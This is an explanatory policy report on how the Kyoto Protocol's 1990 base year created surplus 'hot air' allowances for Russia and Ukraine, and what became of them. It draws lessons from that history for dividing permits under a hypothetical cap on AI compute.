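# Choosing a baseline for a cap on AI compute: lessons from the Kyoto Protocol's 1990 base year and "hot air"

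## How the 1990 baseline gave some countries spare allowances

The *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), or Kyoto Protocol, is a climate treaty that set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of 38 industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Each country's limit was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, which for most was 1990. Soon after 1990 the Soviet Union broke up, its industry shrank, and emissions across the region fell steeply. Russia and Ukraine still received allowances based on their emissions before the decline, far more than they needed. Critics called the excess "hot air".

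Anyone who wants to cap the world's stock of AI chips and divide the total among states or companies faces a similar choice about the date on which to count the chips. A holder with many chips on that date gets a large share, whatever happens to it afterwards.

### From a base year to a number of allowances

Under a cap with tradable allowances, an authority fixes a total for some period, say a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and issues one allowance per tonne. At the end of the period, each participant surrenders one allowance for every tonne it emitted. A participant with allowances left over may sell them, and one that has run short must buy more. The case for allowing trade is that it lowers the cost of meeting the cap. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so if one country can avoid a tonne for 20 dollars and another only for 50, both gain when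 the second pays the first a price in between to make the cut. Paltsev (2000) argued in *The Kyoto Protocol* that any restriction on trading gives up part of that saving.

This reasoning supposes that the seller does make a cut. For some sellers Kyoto's method of allocation removed the need. Article 3.7 of the Kyoto Protocol fixes each country's "assigned amount" for the period:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

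The 5 stands for the five years from 2008 to 2012. Emissions here are the sum of carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of fluorinated gas, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. Each country then issued assigned amount units (AAUs) up to its assigned amount. The UN climate secretariat's *Glossary of climate change acronyms* defines each unit as one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Economists use the term grandfathering for giving out free permits in proportion to past emissions or, for chips, past holdings. Kyoto grandfathered permits among states and adjusted each state's share by a percentage it had negotiated.

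A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and accepted a target of 100%, meaning no increase and no cut, has an assigned amount of 100 million × 100% × 5, or 500 million units. If its economy has since contracted and it now emits 65 million tonnes a year, it uses 325 million units over the five years and has 175 million to spare, even if it took no measures to cut emissions.

The base year matters far more here than the target. If the country had accepted a 5% cut, it would have received 475 million units and still had 150 million to spare. If the treaty had used a base year after the contraction, the country would have received 325 million units and had none to spare. In general, a country has spare units whenever its average yearly emissions stay below its target percentage of its base-year emissions.

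Suppose a second country also emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year, accepted a target of 92%, and still emits 100 million a year. Over the five-year period it holds 460 million units and needs 500 million, so without trade it must cut 40 million tonnes. If it buys 40 million units from the first country instead, the Protocol's rules add them to its assigned amount and subtract them from the seller's. Both countries then comply without cutting emissions, and together they emit 825 million tonnes instead of 785 million. A seller with no spare units would have had to cut its own emissions by 40 million tonnes to make the same sale. Article 3.13 also lets the first country add any unused units to its allowance for later periods, which is known as carry-over or banking.

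The main defence of the arrangement is that the joint limit of 960 million holds in every variant of this example. Aldrich and Koerner (2012), in *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades*, worry about surplus sales, but they grant that an economist could say the Protocol works just as its designers intended, since the overall goal already accounted for the high Eastern European figures. That defence is sound for the legal limit, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would have chosen so loose a limit on purpose.

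### Why 1990, and what each country received

Climate Action Network's *The Quagmire of Baseline Years* (2009) gives two reasons for the choice of 1990. In that year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published its first assessment, and governments began negotiating what became the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The network, an alliance of environmental groups, was defending 1990 against an American preference for 2005, so it had a stake in making the year look well founded. But the choice also had a precedent, because the Convention had already committed industrialised countries to measures aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

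The negotiators considered other baselines. Canada, Iceland and Norway suggested an average over several years, and one draft gave the range as 1988 to 1992. This failed partly because emissions data from before 1990 were incomplete. Japan tried to introduce 1995, but Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, was reluctant to reopen one of the few points on which delegations had agreed early. Neither reason concerned whether 1990 was a normal year for any particular economy. A handful of countries in transition from central planning could use a different base year, but 1990 remained the baseline for everyone else.

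Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, find that the Soviet region's carbon dioxide emissions peaked in the late 1980s. They attribute the sharp fall in the early 1990s to the economic disarray that came with the collapse of the Soviet empire and of central planning. Paltsev puts the fall in carbon emissions across Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union at 34% between 1990 and 1997, close to the drop from 100 to 65 in the example above. Reunified Germany also benefited from the 1990 baseline, though less, because its 1990 figure included emissions from East German industry that soon closed.

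The fall in Paltsev's figure had already happened when delegates met in Kyoto, so nobody needed a forecast to expect a surplus. According to Aldrich and Koerner, Russian officials and foreign negotiators knew that Russia would have surplus allowances, and this was later a factor in its decision to ratify.

The target percentages came out of bargaining. Countries had proposed formulas that used income, population or emissions per person, and could not agree on one. Estrada's draft of 9 December 1997 put Russia and Ukraine at 5% below 1990 and the European Union at 8% below. Near the end of the final meeting delegates walked up to the podium with their own last figures, and the secretariat copied these into the blank annex. Russia and Ukraine came out at 100% of their base year, the EU at 92%. The base-year emissions that the UNFCCC, the Convention's secretariat, lists for each party turn those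 percentages into units:

| Party | Base-year emissions (million tonnes) | Target | Assigned amount, 2008–2012 (million AAUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 3,323 | 100% | 16,617 |
| Ukraine | 921 | 100% | 4,604 |
| European Union | 4,266 | 92% | 19,621 |

Russia and Ukraine together held about 21.2 billion units, more than all fifteen countries then in the EU combined. The difference of five percentage points between their final targets and Estrada's draft was worth about 1.1 billion units in total, while published estimates put the surplus of all countries at 8 to 13 billion. Tougher negotiation over the targets would have removed only a fraction of that surplus if the base year had stayed the same.

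"Hot air" has had several meanings. Paltsev could find no clear author for the phrase, and notes that before Kyoto it referred to credits for carbon that forests and soils absorb. In 1998 the EU defined it as the situation in which a country's assigned amount exceeds its expected emissions. The UN *Glossary of climate change acronyms* gives no quantity, but describes a concern that some governments might meet their targets with minimal effort and then flood the market. Victor and colleagues attribute the term to opponents of the allocation and prefer "carbon surplus". From here on, this report uses "hot air" more narrowly than the EU did, to mean allowances that a country could spare because its emissions had fallen for reasons other than climate policy. A surplus that came from closing coal plants to protect the climate would not count.

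### A gain in quantity and a gain in price

A grandfathered cap can give allowance holders a windfall, or unearned gain, in two ways. One is hot air, which means that a holder has more allowances than it needs. The other is what economists call scarcity rent, the value that an allowance has only because the cap makes allowances scarce.

A power company that emits 100 tonnes and receives 100 free allowances has no hot air. But if allowances trade at 20 dollars, the company has received an asset worth 2,000 dollars. Before the cap, anyone could emit for free, but now a newcomer with no past emissions must pay 2,000 dollars for the same right. The company may also be able to raise its own prices as if it had bought the allowances, because using an allowance means giving up the chance to sell it. If the authority had auctioned the allowances, the 2,000 dollars would have gone to public funds.

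An allocation is worth its size multiplied by the price, and hot air lowers the price because every spare allowance that reaches the market makes the rest less scarce. When Victor and colleagues estimated the value of the Russian and Ukrainian surplus, the surplus in their middle scenario was worth $22 billion or $170 billion, depending on the permit price they assumed. In their "green" scenarios, Western countries' emissions were below their targets without outside help. The surplus was still large, but nobody needed it to comply, so the price was likely to be low or zero.

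Hot air and scarcity rent therefore need different remedies. A better base year can reduce or eliminate hot air, but no base year can eliminate scarcity rent. Free permits under a binding cap are worth money whichever year is chosen, and the choice only determines who receives that money.

### What a compute cap would limit

AI chips are processors that perform very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Companies install them by the thousands in data centres. The American firm Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and one of its models, the H100, serves as a common unit of computing power, or "compute". An inventory of different chips can be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Regulators take an interest in chips because they are physical objects from a small number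 of factories, whereas software is easy to copy.

Here, a compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of AI computing hardware that may be made, held or used. Some proposals use the phrase differently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold of computing resources. Such a threshold applies equally to every developer, so nothing has to be divided and past holdings are irrelevant. A cap on the total stock of hardware, however, has to be divided among states or firms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is closer to this problem because its plan includes ways of locating existing chips, which would have to be done before a cap could be shared out according to holdings. A compute census is a count of the chips that each state or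 firm holds at the reference date, the date chosen for sharing out the cap.

Suppose a census finds three companies with 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a treaty caps the total at 100,000 and grants free permits to match. All three companies want to expand, so there are no spare permits, or "hot air". The companies still receive scarcity rent. If the right to run one H100-equivalent for a year sells for 3,000 dollars (an invented figure), the largest company receives permits worth 180 million dollars a year and the smallest 30 million. A fourth company, founded a month after the reference date, receives none and has to buy them from its rivals. As long as demand for chips keeps growing, the windfalls from a binding cap would mainly come from scarcity, and the Soviet surplus is a poor guide to their size.

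Spare permits could still turn up. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI chip production monitoring*, a draft treaty article with commentary, puts the life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years. A company that went bankrupt, or a country that could no longer import replacements, would soon hold permits for chips it no longer had. If the second company's stock of chips fell from 30,000 to 20,000, it would have 10,000 permits to sell without having done anything to earn them. This is the closest chip equivalent of the Soviet collapse, though emitting a tonne uses up an AAU for good, while a permit to hold a chip could be reused the next year for another chip.

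As of early December 2026, no international compute cap is in force, and the two governments that would matter most, the US and China, are not close to one. ABC News reported that they agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), their presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions. Neither agreement limits chips. Earlier in September, President Trump had rejected a slowdown in AI development. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the executive who had proposed pacing development conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be out of reach.

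Existing controls are national. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that supply large amounts of computing capacity to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Such a rule governs who may buy or use American chips. It does not set a world total or allot shares, but it does affect how many chips a later census would find in each country.

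## Measuring how much of a surplus was unearned

Putting a value on hot air takes one subtraction and one multiplication. An analyst estimates what a country would have emitted with no climate policy, subtracts that from its assigned amount, and multiplies the remainder by the price of an allowance:

hot air = assigned amount − emissions without climate policy

The law-journal article *"Hot Air" as Precedent for Developing Countries* (Batruch 1998) defines hot air as a country's assigned amount minus what its emissions would have been without climate policy. The treaty fixes the assigned amount, and allowances have a market price once they trade. Emissions without climate policy are hard to measure because nobody observes them. National inventories record actual emissions, which are lower by the amount the country's policies cut.

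The country in the earlier example has 500 million units, and its shrunken economy would emit 325 million tonnes over five years. If it also closes some coal plants to protect the climate and emits only 300 million tonnes, it has 200 million spare units. Of these, 175 million are hot air and 25 million reflect its own effort. A regulator who wanted to cancel only the hot air couldn't tell from the units themselves which ones to cancel, because they are all identical.

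### Why the forecasts disagreed

Before the period begins, the no-policy figure has to be a forecast. Paltsev collected several forecasts for Russia, whose limit equalled its 1990 emissions. They are in tonnes of carbon, the usual unit at the time. One tonne of carbon corresponds to about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because a carbon dioxide molecule weighs 44/12 times as much as a carbon atom.

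| Forecast | Russian emissions in 2010 (million tonnes of carbon) | Surplus against 1990 level of 647 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian government, 1995 | 621 | 26 |
| Russian government, 1997 | 695 | −48 |
| Russian government, 1999 | 575 | 72 |
| International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), 1998 | 475 | 172 |
| US Department of Energy, 2000 (Russian share estimated by Paltsev) | 448 | 199 |

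The Russian forecast from the year of the Kyoto meeting implied a shortage of allowances. A government about to negotiate a limit has an interest in predicting high emissions, but Russia may not have inflated its forecast deliberately. Russian output grew in 1997, fell by 4.9% in 1998 and grew by 3.2% in 1999, and Paltsev attributes most of the disagreement among forecasts to these swings. In his own model, the surplus depended heavily on economic growth. If the former Soviet economies grew by 2% a year from 2000 to 2010, Russia's surplus in 2010 was 199 million tonnes of carbon. At 4% it was 79 million, and at 5.3% Russia was 2 million tonnes short.

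Even the starting point, the former Soviet Union's 1990 emissions, was uncertain. Estimates from models of the period ranged from 960 to 1,500 million tonnes of carbon, and many publications did not specify which countries they had included.

### Six scenarios for Russia and Ukraine

Victor and colleagues used six scenarios of the world energy system rather than a single forecast. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, had developed the scenarios with the World Energy Council. They cover the former Soviet Union as a single region and give emissions only once a decade, so Victor and colleagues interpolated to estimate emissions for 2008–2012. They then assigned 63% of the region's emissions to Russia and 17% to Ukraine, the two countries' shares in 1990.

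| Scenario | Main assumptions | Russian surplus | Ukrainian surplus | Both | Both, as carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | High growth, plentiful oil and gas | 102 | 28 | 130 | 477 |
| A2 | High growth, heavy use of coal | 9 | 3 | 12 | 44 |
| A3 | High growth, shift to nuclear and renewables | 367 | 101 | 468 | 1,716 |
| B | "Middle course", moderate growth | 877 | 241 | 1,117 | 4,096 |
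| C1 | "Green", nuclear power phased out | 532 | 146 | 677 | 2,482 |
| C2 | "Green", new types of reactor | 552 | 152 | 703 | 2,578 |

*Million tonnes over the five years 2008–2012, of carbon except in the last column. Some totals differ by one because of rounding.*

All six scenarios produce a surplus, but the largest is more than ninety times the smallest and comes from the scenario that expert reviewers thought most likely. In scenario B, the former Soviet economies produce less in 2020 than in any other scenario, and this lower output frees more allowances than the environmental measures in the two green scenarios do.

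C1 and C2 include a carbon tax that starts after 2000 and rises to $200 a ton by 2100, so some of the surplus in them would count as earned. Only the other four are no-policy scenarios, which can be used to measure hot air in the strict sense. Leaving out C1 and C2 doesn't narrow the range, since both fall inside it.

Victor and colleagues used prices of $20, $50 and $150 per ton of carbon, in 1990 dollars. The lowest came from the range in a White House study that many analysts had criticised for assuming cheap emissions cuts and efficient markets. The other two represented optimistic and pessimistic results from economic models with more realistic assumptions. At the lowest and highest prices, the 1,117 million tonnes in scenario B are worth the $22 billion and $170 billion already mentioned, and at the middle price they are worth about $56 billion. The lowest and highest totals average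 $4 billion and $34 billion a year over five years. Russia then earned about $10 billion a year from exporting natural gas.

The size of the surplus and the price of allowances are linked, so an analyst cannot choose them separately. In scenario A2, fast growth leaves few spare allowances and many countries short of them. Victor and colleagues therefore rule out a price as low as $20 in that scenario, and even at $150 the surplus is worth only $1.8 billion. In scenario B, the East's economy is weak, so it has allowances to sell, while the West is growing and burning coal, so it needs to buy them.

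That Western demand was the least certain part of the valuation. North America accounted for over two thirds of it in scenario B, and the United States never ratified the Protocol. Victor and colleagues also noted that cheap credits from projects in developing countries might keep the price at a few dollars, which would limit the five-year total to perhaps $10 billion or less.

Their work also identifies a smaller gain from the choice of base year. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania used their right to choose a base year before 1990, and their emissions in those earlier years were 15% to 17% higher than in 1990. This changed Eastern Europe's average target from 7% below the 1990 level to 3.3% above it. On regional emissions of 284 million tonnes of carbon a year, the difference is more than 500 million allowances over the five years.

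### How the estimate compares with later counts

The central estimate is about 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 4.1 billion allowances, with 3.2 billion for Russia and 0.9 billion for Ukraine. Later estimates were much higher. *Bursting Kyoto's Hot Air Bubble (COP18 analysis)*, written by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch after the 2012 climate conference in Doha, counts almost 7 billion spare allowances for Russia, 3 billion for Ukraine and 13 billion for all countries together.

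Official records support a lower figure for Russia. According to UNFCCC data, its registry held 16.61 billion AAUs at the end of 2010, and by the end of 2017 Russia had retired 11.19 billion, meaning it had used them to cover its emissions. The difference of 5.4 billion is still well above the 3.2 billion in scenario B, the highest of the six scenarios.

Part of the gap arises because Victor and colleagues counted only carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels, which made up 79% of Russia's greenhouse gas emissions in 1990. If emissions of the other gases fell at the same rate, their estimates rise to about 4.1 billion for Russia and 1.1 billion for Ukraine. That assumption was disputed. Another research group had calculated that including the other gases could cut the region's surplus by nearly 60%, mostly because of methane. Victor and colleagues distrusted that result because it relied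 on American cost data.

They also left out forests, where the uncertainty was as large as the surplus. Estimates for Russian forests in the early 1990s ranged from absorbing 184 million tonnes of carbon a year to releasing 69 million.

For Ukraine, the method of splitting the regional total mattered more. Splitting it according to each country's 1990 share assumes that both countries' emissions fell by the same percentage (27% in scenario B). But if Carbon Market Watch's figure of 3 billion is right, Ukraine's emissions averaged about 65% below their base-year level.

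Russia's surplus kept growing after the commitment period began. Its emissions in 2007 were 34% below the 1990 level, according to *The Dead Souls* (Korppoo and Spencer, 2009), and the global financial crisis then cut industrial output again. Estimates of the surplus rose from 3.3 to 4 billion tonnes in 2008 to a range of 3.5 to 5 billion a year later.

After the commitment period ends, an analyst can count any fall in emissions before a chosen date as unearned, instead of using a forecast. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) counted as hot air any fall in the transition economies' emissions between their base years and 1997, the year of the Kyoto meeting. That gives 2.22 billion tonnes a year, or about 11 billion over the period. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used the final emissions data and put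 hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. The participating countries together beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. The remaining 0.2 billion does not measure the effect of climate policy, which the paper did not quantify.

Anyone can check the result of using a dividing date against published inventories, but the method assumes that emissions would have stayed at their 1997 level without climate policy. A strong economic recovery would have made the 2.22 billion estimate too high. The recession of 2008–2009 tended to make it too low, because it freed allowances that the method doesn't count as hot air.

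An authority that issued permits for AI chips would face the same difficulty. The company in the earlier example whose stock fell from 30,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents has 10,000 spare permits. If it lost customers, all 10,000 are a windfall. If it rewrote its software to do the same work on fewer chips so that it could sell permits, it earned them. A census would show the same number of chips in either case. Forecasting would probably also be harder than it was for emissions. Power stations and steelworks run for decades, so a country's past emissions help predict its future ones, but chips last only a few years, so a five-year forecast is mostly about chips that haven't been made yet.

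### Germany's easier target

The Protocol allowed the EU to pool its members' limits. When the members agreed in 1998 how to divide their joint cut of 8%, Germany accepted a cut of 21%. *Greenhouse gas reductions in Germany and the UK* (Eichhammer, Boede and colleagues, 2001), a study for the German environment agency, reports that the main argument for such a large cut was that reunification had already reduced Germany's emissions.

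Germany's partners thus took the eastern collapse into account when they set its target, which nobody did effectively for Russia. By 2010 Germany's emissions had fallen by 23%, according to Karapin (2012), only two percentage points more than its target required, so it did not have a vast stock of allowances to sell. It still gained, because the collapse made the required 21% cut easier to achieve.

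To find out how much less, Eichhammer and colleagues estimated what they call "wall-fall profits", the part of the reduction that came from the special circumstances of the early 1990s. They built a Germany that had never reunified:

- East and West each start from their actual output and carbon intensity in 1990. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of output.
- Until 1995 both economies grow at the EU average. Western carbon intensity follows its actual path, and eastern intensity continues the East German trend of 1985 to 1989.
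- After 1995 both follow the actual rates of unified Germany, on the assumption that the shock had worn off.

Without reunification, Germany would have emitted 992.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2000. Its actual emissions, corrected for mild weather, were 887.6 million tonnes, so reunification reduced emissions by about 105 million tonnes. Faster economic growth added roughly 10 million tonnes, and lower carbon intensity removed 115 million. The saving came from replacing wasteful, lignite-burning industry, and by 1994 eastern output was already back above its 1990 level.

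They calculated the effect of policy by adding up the estimated effects of individual measures, such as 10.6 million tonnes from a law that guaranteed payment for renewable electricity.

| Reduction in 2000, compared with no reunification and no policy | Reunification | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from energy | 104.9 million tonnes (60%) | 70.7 million tonnes (40%) |
| All six Kyoto gases | 112.9 million tonnes (47%) | 127.4 million tonnes (53%) |

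Policy accounts for more of the fall than reunification in the second row because of methane and nitrous oxide. Landfill rules cut emissions by about 26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and an agreement with two chemical producers cut them by about the same amount. Reunification contributed only 8 million tonnes to the fall in gases other than carbon dioxide.

The split between the two columns is less exact than the decimal places make it look. The policy column includes 7.8 million tonnes from housing modernisation and subsidies in eastern Germany, most of which a separate West German government would have had no reason to fund.

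By 2000, reunification had cut Germany's emissions by 8.5% of their 1990 level. Subtracting that from Germany's 21% target leaves 12.5%, still more than the 8% cut the EU accepted as a whole. Germany's partners therefore shared in the gain, which left room for looser limits on their own emissions. The reunification effect equals about 2.5% of the EU's base-year emissions, or nearly a third of the joint 8% cut.

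Recent work suggests that reunification's share may have been larger. Eichhammer and colleagues used the West's actual carbon intensity in their imaginary Germany, which assumes that reunification did not change it. *Did reunification affect CO2 emissions in West Germany?* (Orfanidis and Sonnabend, 2026) compares the West with a weighted average of other rich countries, chosen to match its emissions per person up to 1989. By 2000, West Germans emitted 2.79 tonnes less per person than this average, or about 21% less.

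For some 65 million people, that is roughly 180 million tonnes a year, more than Eichhammer and colleagues found for reunification and energy policy combined. The new figure probably includes some effects of policy. The United States, Switzerland and Japan make up almost the whole comparison group, so anything West Germany did differently from them after 1990 shows up as an effect of reunification. Orfanidis and Sonnabend list tighter environmental regulation among the likely causes. Their result is a reason to doubt that the 60/40 split is exact and to suspect that it overstates policy's share, but it can't provide a replacement.

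### Did hardship earn the surplus?

Batruch reports that the transition economies thought it natural to have the same base year as other industrialised countries, and did not believe they had a surplus because they expected to recover. Ukraine's deputy environment minister, Yaroslav Movchan, told her that emissions would return to their earlier levels. She says negotiators at Kyoto also generally expected some recovery, and were reluctant to put further constraints on countries in economic trouble. The climate convention already promised such countries "a certain degree of flexibility". Michael Grubb, a British researcher who attended the talks, called the extra allowances a "safety margin".

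By 2009 Russia was also claiming credit for the fall in its emissions. Korppoo and Spencer connect its sense of entitlement to the economic and social upheaval of the 1990s. They quote the head of the Russian delegation as saying that the drop had "to a significant extent compensated for the growth" in other countries. Russia has kept the 1990 baseline since. Under the Paris Agreement, it pledged to bring emissions to 70% of the 1990 level by 2030, taking absorption by forests into account, although emissions had already been at 66% in 2007.

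The surplus could still be a windfall even though it came with hardship. People in Russia and Ukraine lost work and income as emissions fell, but they would have lost just as much without a climate treaty. Their losses may be grounds for compensation, but the allowances were a poorly targeted form of it, because their number depended on how much a country had polluted in 1990. If two countries' economies shrank equally, the one with dirtier industry got more. Eastern Germany lost about a third of its output in two years and more than 60% of its manufacturing, yet it received no allowances of its own to sell.

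Russia has a better argument that economic reform earned part of its surplus. Industrial emissions in the transition economies fell by 45% between 1990 and 2010, and Morel and Shishlov attribute roughly 70% of this to lower emissions per unit of output and the rest to lower output. They could not tell whether industry had become more efficient, changed fuels or moved into lighter products. Some of the reduction must have taken deliberate and unpopular decisions, so it would be too harsh to say that these countries did nothing.

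Britain, like Russia, cut its emissions through policies adopted mainly for reasons other than the climate. It opened its energy markets to competition in the early 1990s and power companies switched from coal to gas. Eichhammer and colleagues credit this with 47% of the British reduction. For someone designing a cap, a cut is earned only if the allowances caused it, so neither the cut from Britain's switch to gas nor the cut from Russia's restructuring was earned.

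The delegation head was right that the fall in Russia's emissions had benefited the atmosphere. But as Korppoo and Spencer point out, the benefit disappears if another country buys the spare allowances and emits more. The climate would be better off only if Russia took credit for the fall instead of selling the allowances.

The claim about recovery is different because, if it were true, there would be no surplus. That was a defensible forecast in 1997, and Paltsev's high-growth run produced the same result three years later, but Russia alone ended up with a surplus of 5.4 billion allowances. Victor and colleagues calculated that, in scenario B, Russia and Ukraine would not have used up their surplus until 2040 even if the 1990 ceiling had stayed in place. Still, a country that accepts a limit before it knows how fast it will grow has good reason to ask for extra allowances to cover its own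 emissions if growth returns, though this does not justify selling the ones it turns out not to need.

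## What became of the spare allowances

Critics of the 1990 baseline feared that countries short of allowances would buy billions of spare allowances from Russia and Ukraine instead of cutting their own emissions. Trading began in 2008, and direct sales in the first two years came to 178 million allowances, less than 2% of the surplus. Russia and Ukraine transferred a larger number abroad as project credits. Most of the rest were never sold, and by 2012 an allowance cost less than half a euro.

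### Sales between governments

Japan bought most of the allowances that changed hands. The World Bank's *State and Trends of the Carbon Market 2010* (2010) records sales of 23 million AAUs for $276 million in 2008 and 155 million for $2.0 billion in 2009, when the Czech Republic and Ukraine were the main sellers. Japan's government wanted about 100 million Kyoto units of all kinds and had already bought 96 million, mostly AAUs. Japanese companies, which had voluntary targets, had bought about 54 million more. The fifteen western European governments that shared the EU's target needed more units than Japan but had contracted for only 40 million AAUs, along with six times as many credits from emission-cutting projects.

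AAUs were a more predictable purchase than project credits. Projects often ran late or cut emissions by less than their developers had promised, and the World Bank expected fewer than half of the contracted credits to arrive by the end of 2012. A government with spare AAUs could transfer an exact number in a single deal, which suited a buyer with a small gap to close before the period ended.

Demand for the surplus was far too small. Governments had more than 10 billion spare AAUs and hoped to sell 1.8 billion of them by 2012. The World Bank estimated that buyers would want only 230 million more Kyoto units of any kind over three years, beyond those they had already contracted. Russia and Ukraine therefore could not expect to earn even $22 billion, the lowest value that Victor and colleagues had calculated for them in their middle scenario. All sellers of AAUs together took in about $2.3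 billion in 2008 and 2009.

### Green Investment Schemes

A government that bought hot air had to explain to its taxpayers why it was paying for a fall in emissions that had happened years earlier. Sellers responded with Green Investment Schemes, promising to spend the revenue on energy efficiency and other emission cuts. Sharmina, Tuerk and colleagues describe the purpose as protecting the climate integrity of trade in excess allowances.

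In a well-drafted contract, the two governments agree which kinds of project qualify, when the seller must spend the money, how it will report results and what happens if it defaults. The buyer then pays in advance, and an agency in the selling country chooses and funds the projects. Most deals in 2009 closed at €10 per AAU, but a few closed at €8 to €9 because they lacked a clear spending plan.

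Even a seller that keeps its promise may not make up for the extra emissions. Suppose it sells one AAU for €10 and spends the money on projects that cut emissions at €20 a tonne. It avoids half a tonne, while the buyer may emit a full tonne more. The projects fully offset that tonne only if they cost no more per tonne than the price of an AAU and would not have gone ahead anyway. If the price of an AAU halves, each sale pays for half as much reduction.

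In 2009 Ukraine sold 30 million AAUs to Japan for $375 million. The agreement earmarked the money for planting forests, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine returns 2.5 million euros in unspent 'green investments' to Japan*. Auditors later alleged that Yulia Tymoshenko's government had misapplied about $290 million of the proceeds, and that senior officials had used it to hide gaps in the national pension fund, according to The Moscow Times' *Audit Finds Abuses by Tymoshenko Cabinet* (2010).

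The evidence on the pension payments is mixed. Tymoshenko's opponents made the accusation after taking office, and she denied wrongdoing. In April 2010, Japan complained to Ukraine about missing money, but Electricity Forum's *Japan still buying Ukraine carbon permits* reports that Japan made its own checks and did not object to buying more permits.

Ukraine earned €440 million from its sales in 2009 and 2010 and had to return whatever it had not spent by 2012. The administration of Viktor Yanukovych, who became president in 2010, told Japan that it had spent everything, but a later audit found €20 million left over. Prosecutors accused one of his allies of embezzling €16 million and then let the case lapse. After long talks, Japan allowed Ukraine to keep €15 million for energy saving and underground trains, and in February 2016 Ukraine sent back the first €2.5 million of the rest. *Audit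 of the state budget funds, allocated to implementation of the Kyoto*, by Ukraine's state auditor, the Accounting Chamber, found that spending in 2010 and 2011 had been lawful but that the environment ministry had not managed the money effectively.

Japan had paid in advance, so it could do little except ask for its money back or buy elsewhere. In 2010 Estonia made about half of all AAU sales, and Ukraine lost its place as the leading seller. The 2011 edition of *State and Trends of the Carbon Market* suggests that the reports of misuse were the reason. Latvia, the Czech Republic and Poland did better, and were already inviting bids for their first projects in 2010. The World Bank recommended that sellers keep the revenue in separate accounts and let an independent institution experienced in project finance run the scheme.

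### Why the price collapsed

According to Climate Action Network's *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?* (2012), the price of an AAU fell from €13 in 2008 to less than €0.50 in 2012. The 2008 figure may be too high for a typical sale, since the World Bank's totals for that year imply an average of $12, or about €8 at the exchange rate then. The price fell by more than 90% from either starting figure.

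| Year | AAUs sold | Price per AAU | Main sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 23 million | about €8 on average, up to €13 | – |
| 2009 | 155 million | €8–10 | Czech Republic, Ukraine |
| 2010 | fewer than in 2009 | €5–7 | Estonia, Czech Republic, Poland |
| 2012 | – | under €0.50 | – |

The United States, the largest potential buyer of allowances, withdrew from the Protocol in 2001, before the market opened. Persson and Azar (2003), in *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, used a model of the energy system and concluded that the withdrawal would substantially lower the permit price. Shishlov and colleagues calculate from the final emissions data that if the United States and Canada had taken part, the margin by which countries beat their combined target would have been a net billion tonnes a year smaller.

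Over the five years that is 5 billion allowances, enough to create a busy market where there had been hardly any buyers, but less than half of the roughly 11 billion allowances of hot air. If the United States had taken part, the price would have been higher and the surplus smaller, and many more spare allowances would have ended up covering real emissions. The surplus looked harmless because few allowances were traded, and that was partly because the largest emitter was absent.

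The recession then reduced the remaining demand. Japan's emissions fell by 6.4% in 2008 alone, and in 2010 the World Bank's estimate of demand from private companies was 30% lower than the year before. The same recession enlarged the surplus in eastern Europe. A shock that lowers emissions everywhere reduces the number of permits buyers need while increasing the number sellers have to spare.

Doubts about the period after 2012 also depressed the price. Holders can refuse a low offer if they expect to use or sell their allowances later, but by 2010 the European Commission was proposing to ban or limit carry-over, which encouraged them to sell before the period ended. Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Menace* (2012) adds that Japan, Canada and the United States had indicated they would not accept binding targets for the second period, while the EU and Norway had said they would not use AAUs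 to meet theirs. If nobody would need an AAU after 2012, it was worth only what the few remaining buyers in the first period would pay.

### Did the large sellers hold back?

Some economists had expected a much higher price because they thought the large sellers would restrict supply. A seller with a big share of the market gains by keeping some of its allowances, since each extra one it offers lowers the price of all the others. Persson and Azar thought that Russia and Ukraine could raise the price this way. One forecast put the price at $73 a tonne of carbon (about $20 a tonne of carbon dioxide) if the large sellers didn't hold back, and 44% higher, at $105 (about $29), if they did.

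Russia, which held about half of the surplus, did stay out of the market. The World Bank said in 2011 that this was because Russia had not prepared the regulations it needed to sell, so Russia was probably not trying to raise the price. Latvia acted more like the sellers in the forecast and stopped offering AAUs when the price was low. But Latvia was a small seller, and Estonia, the Czech Republic and Poland kept looking for buyers.

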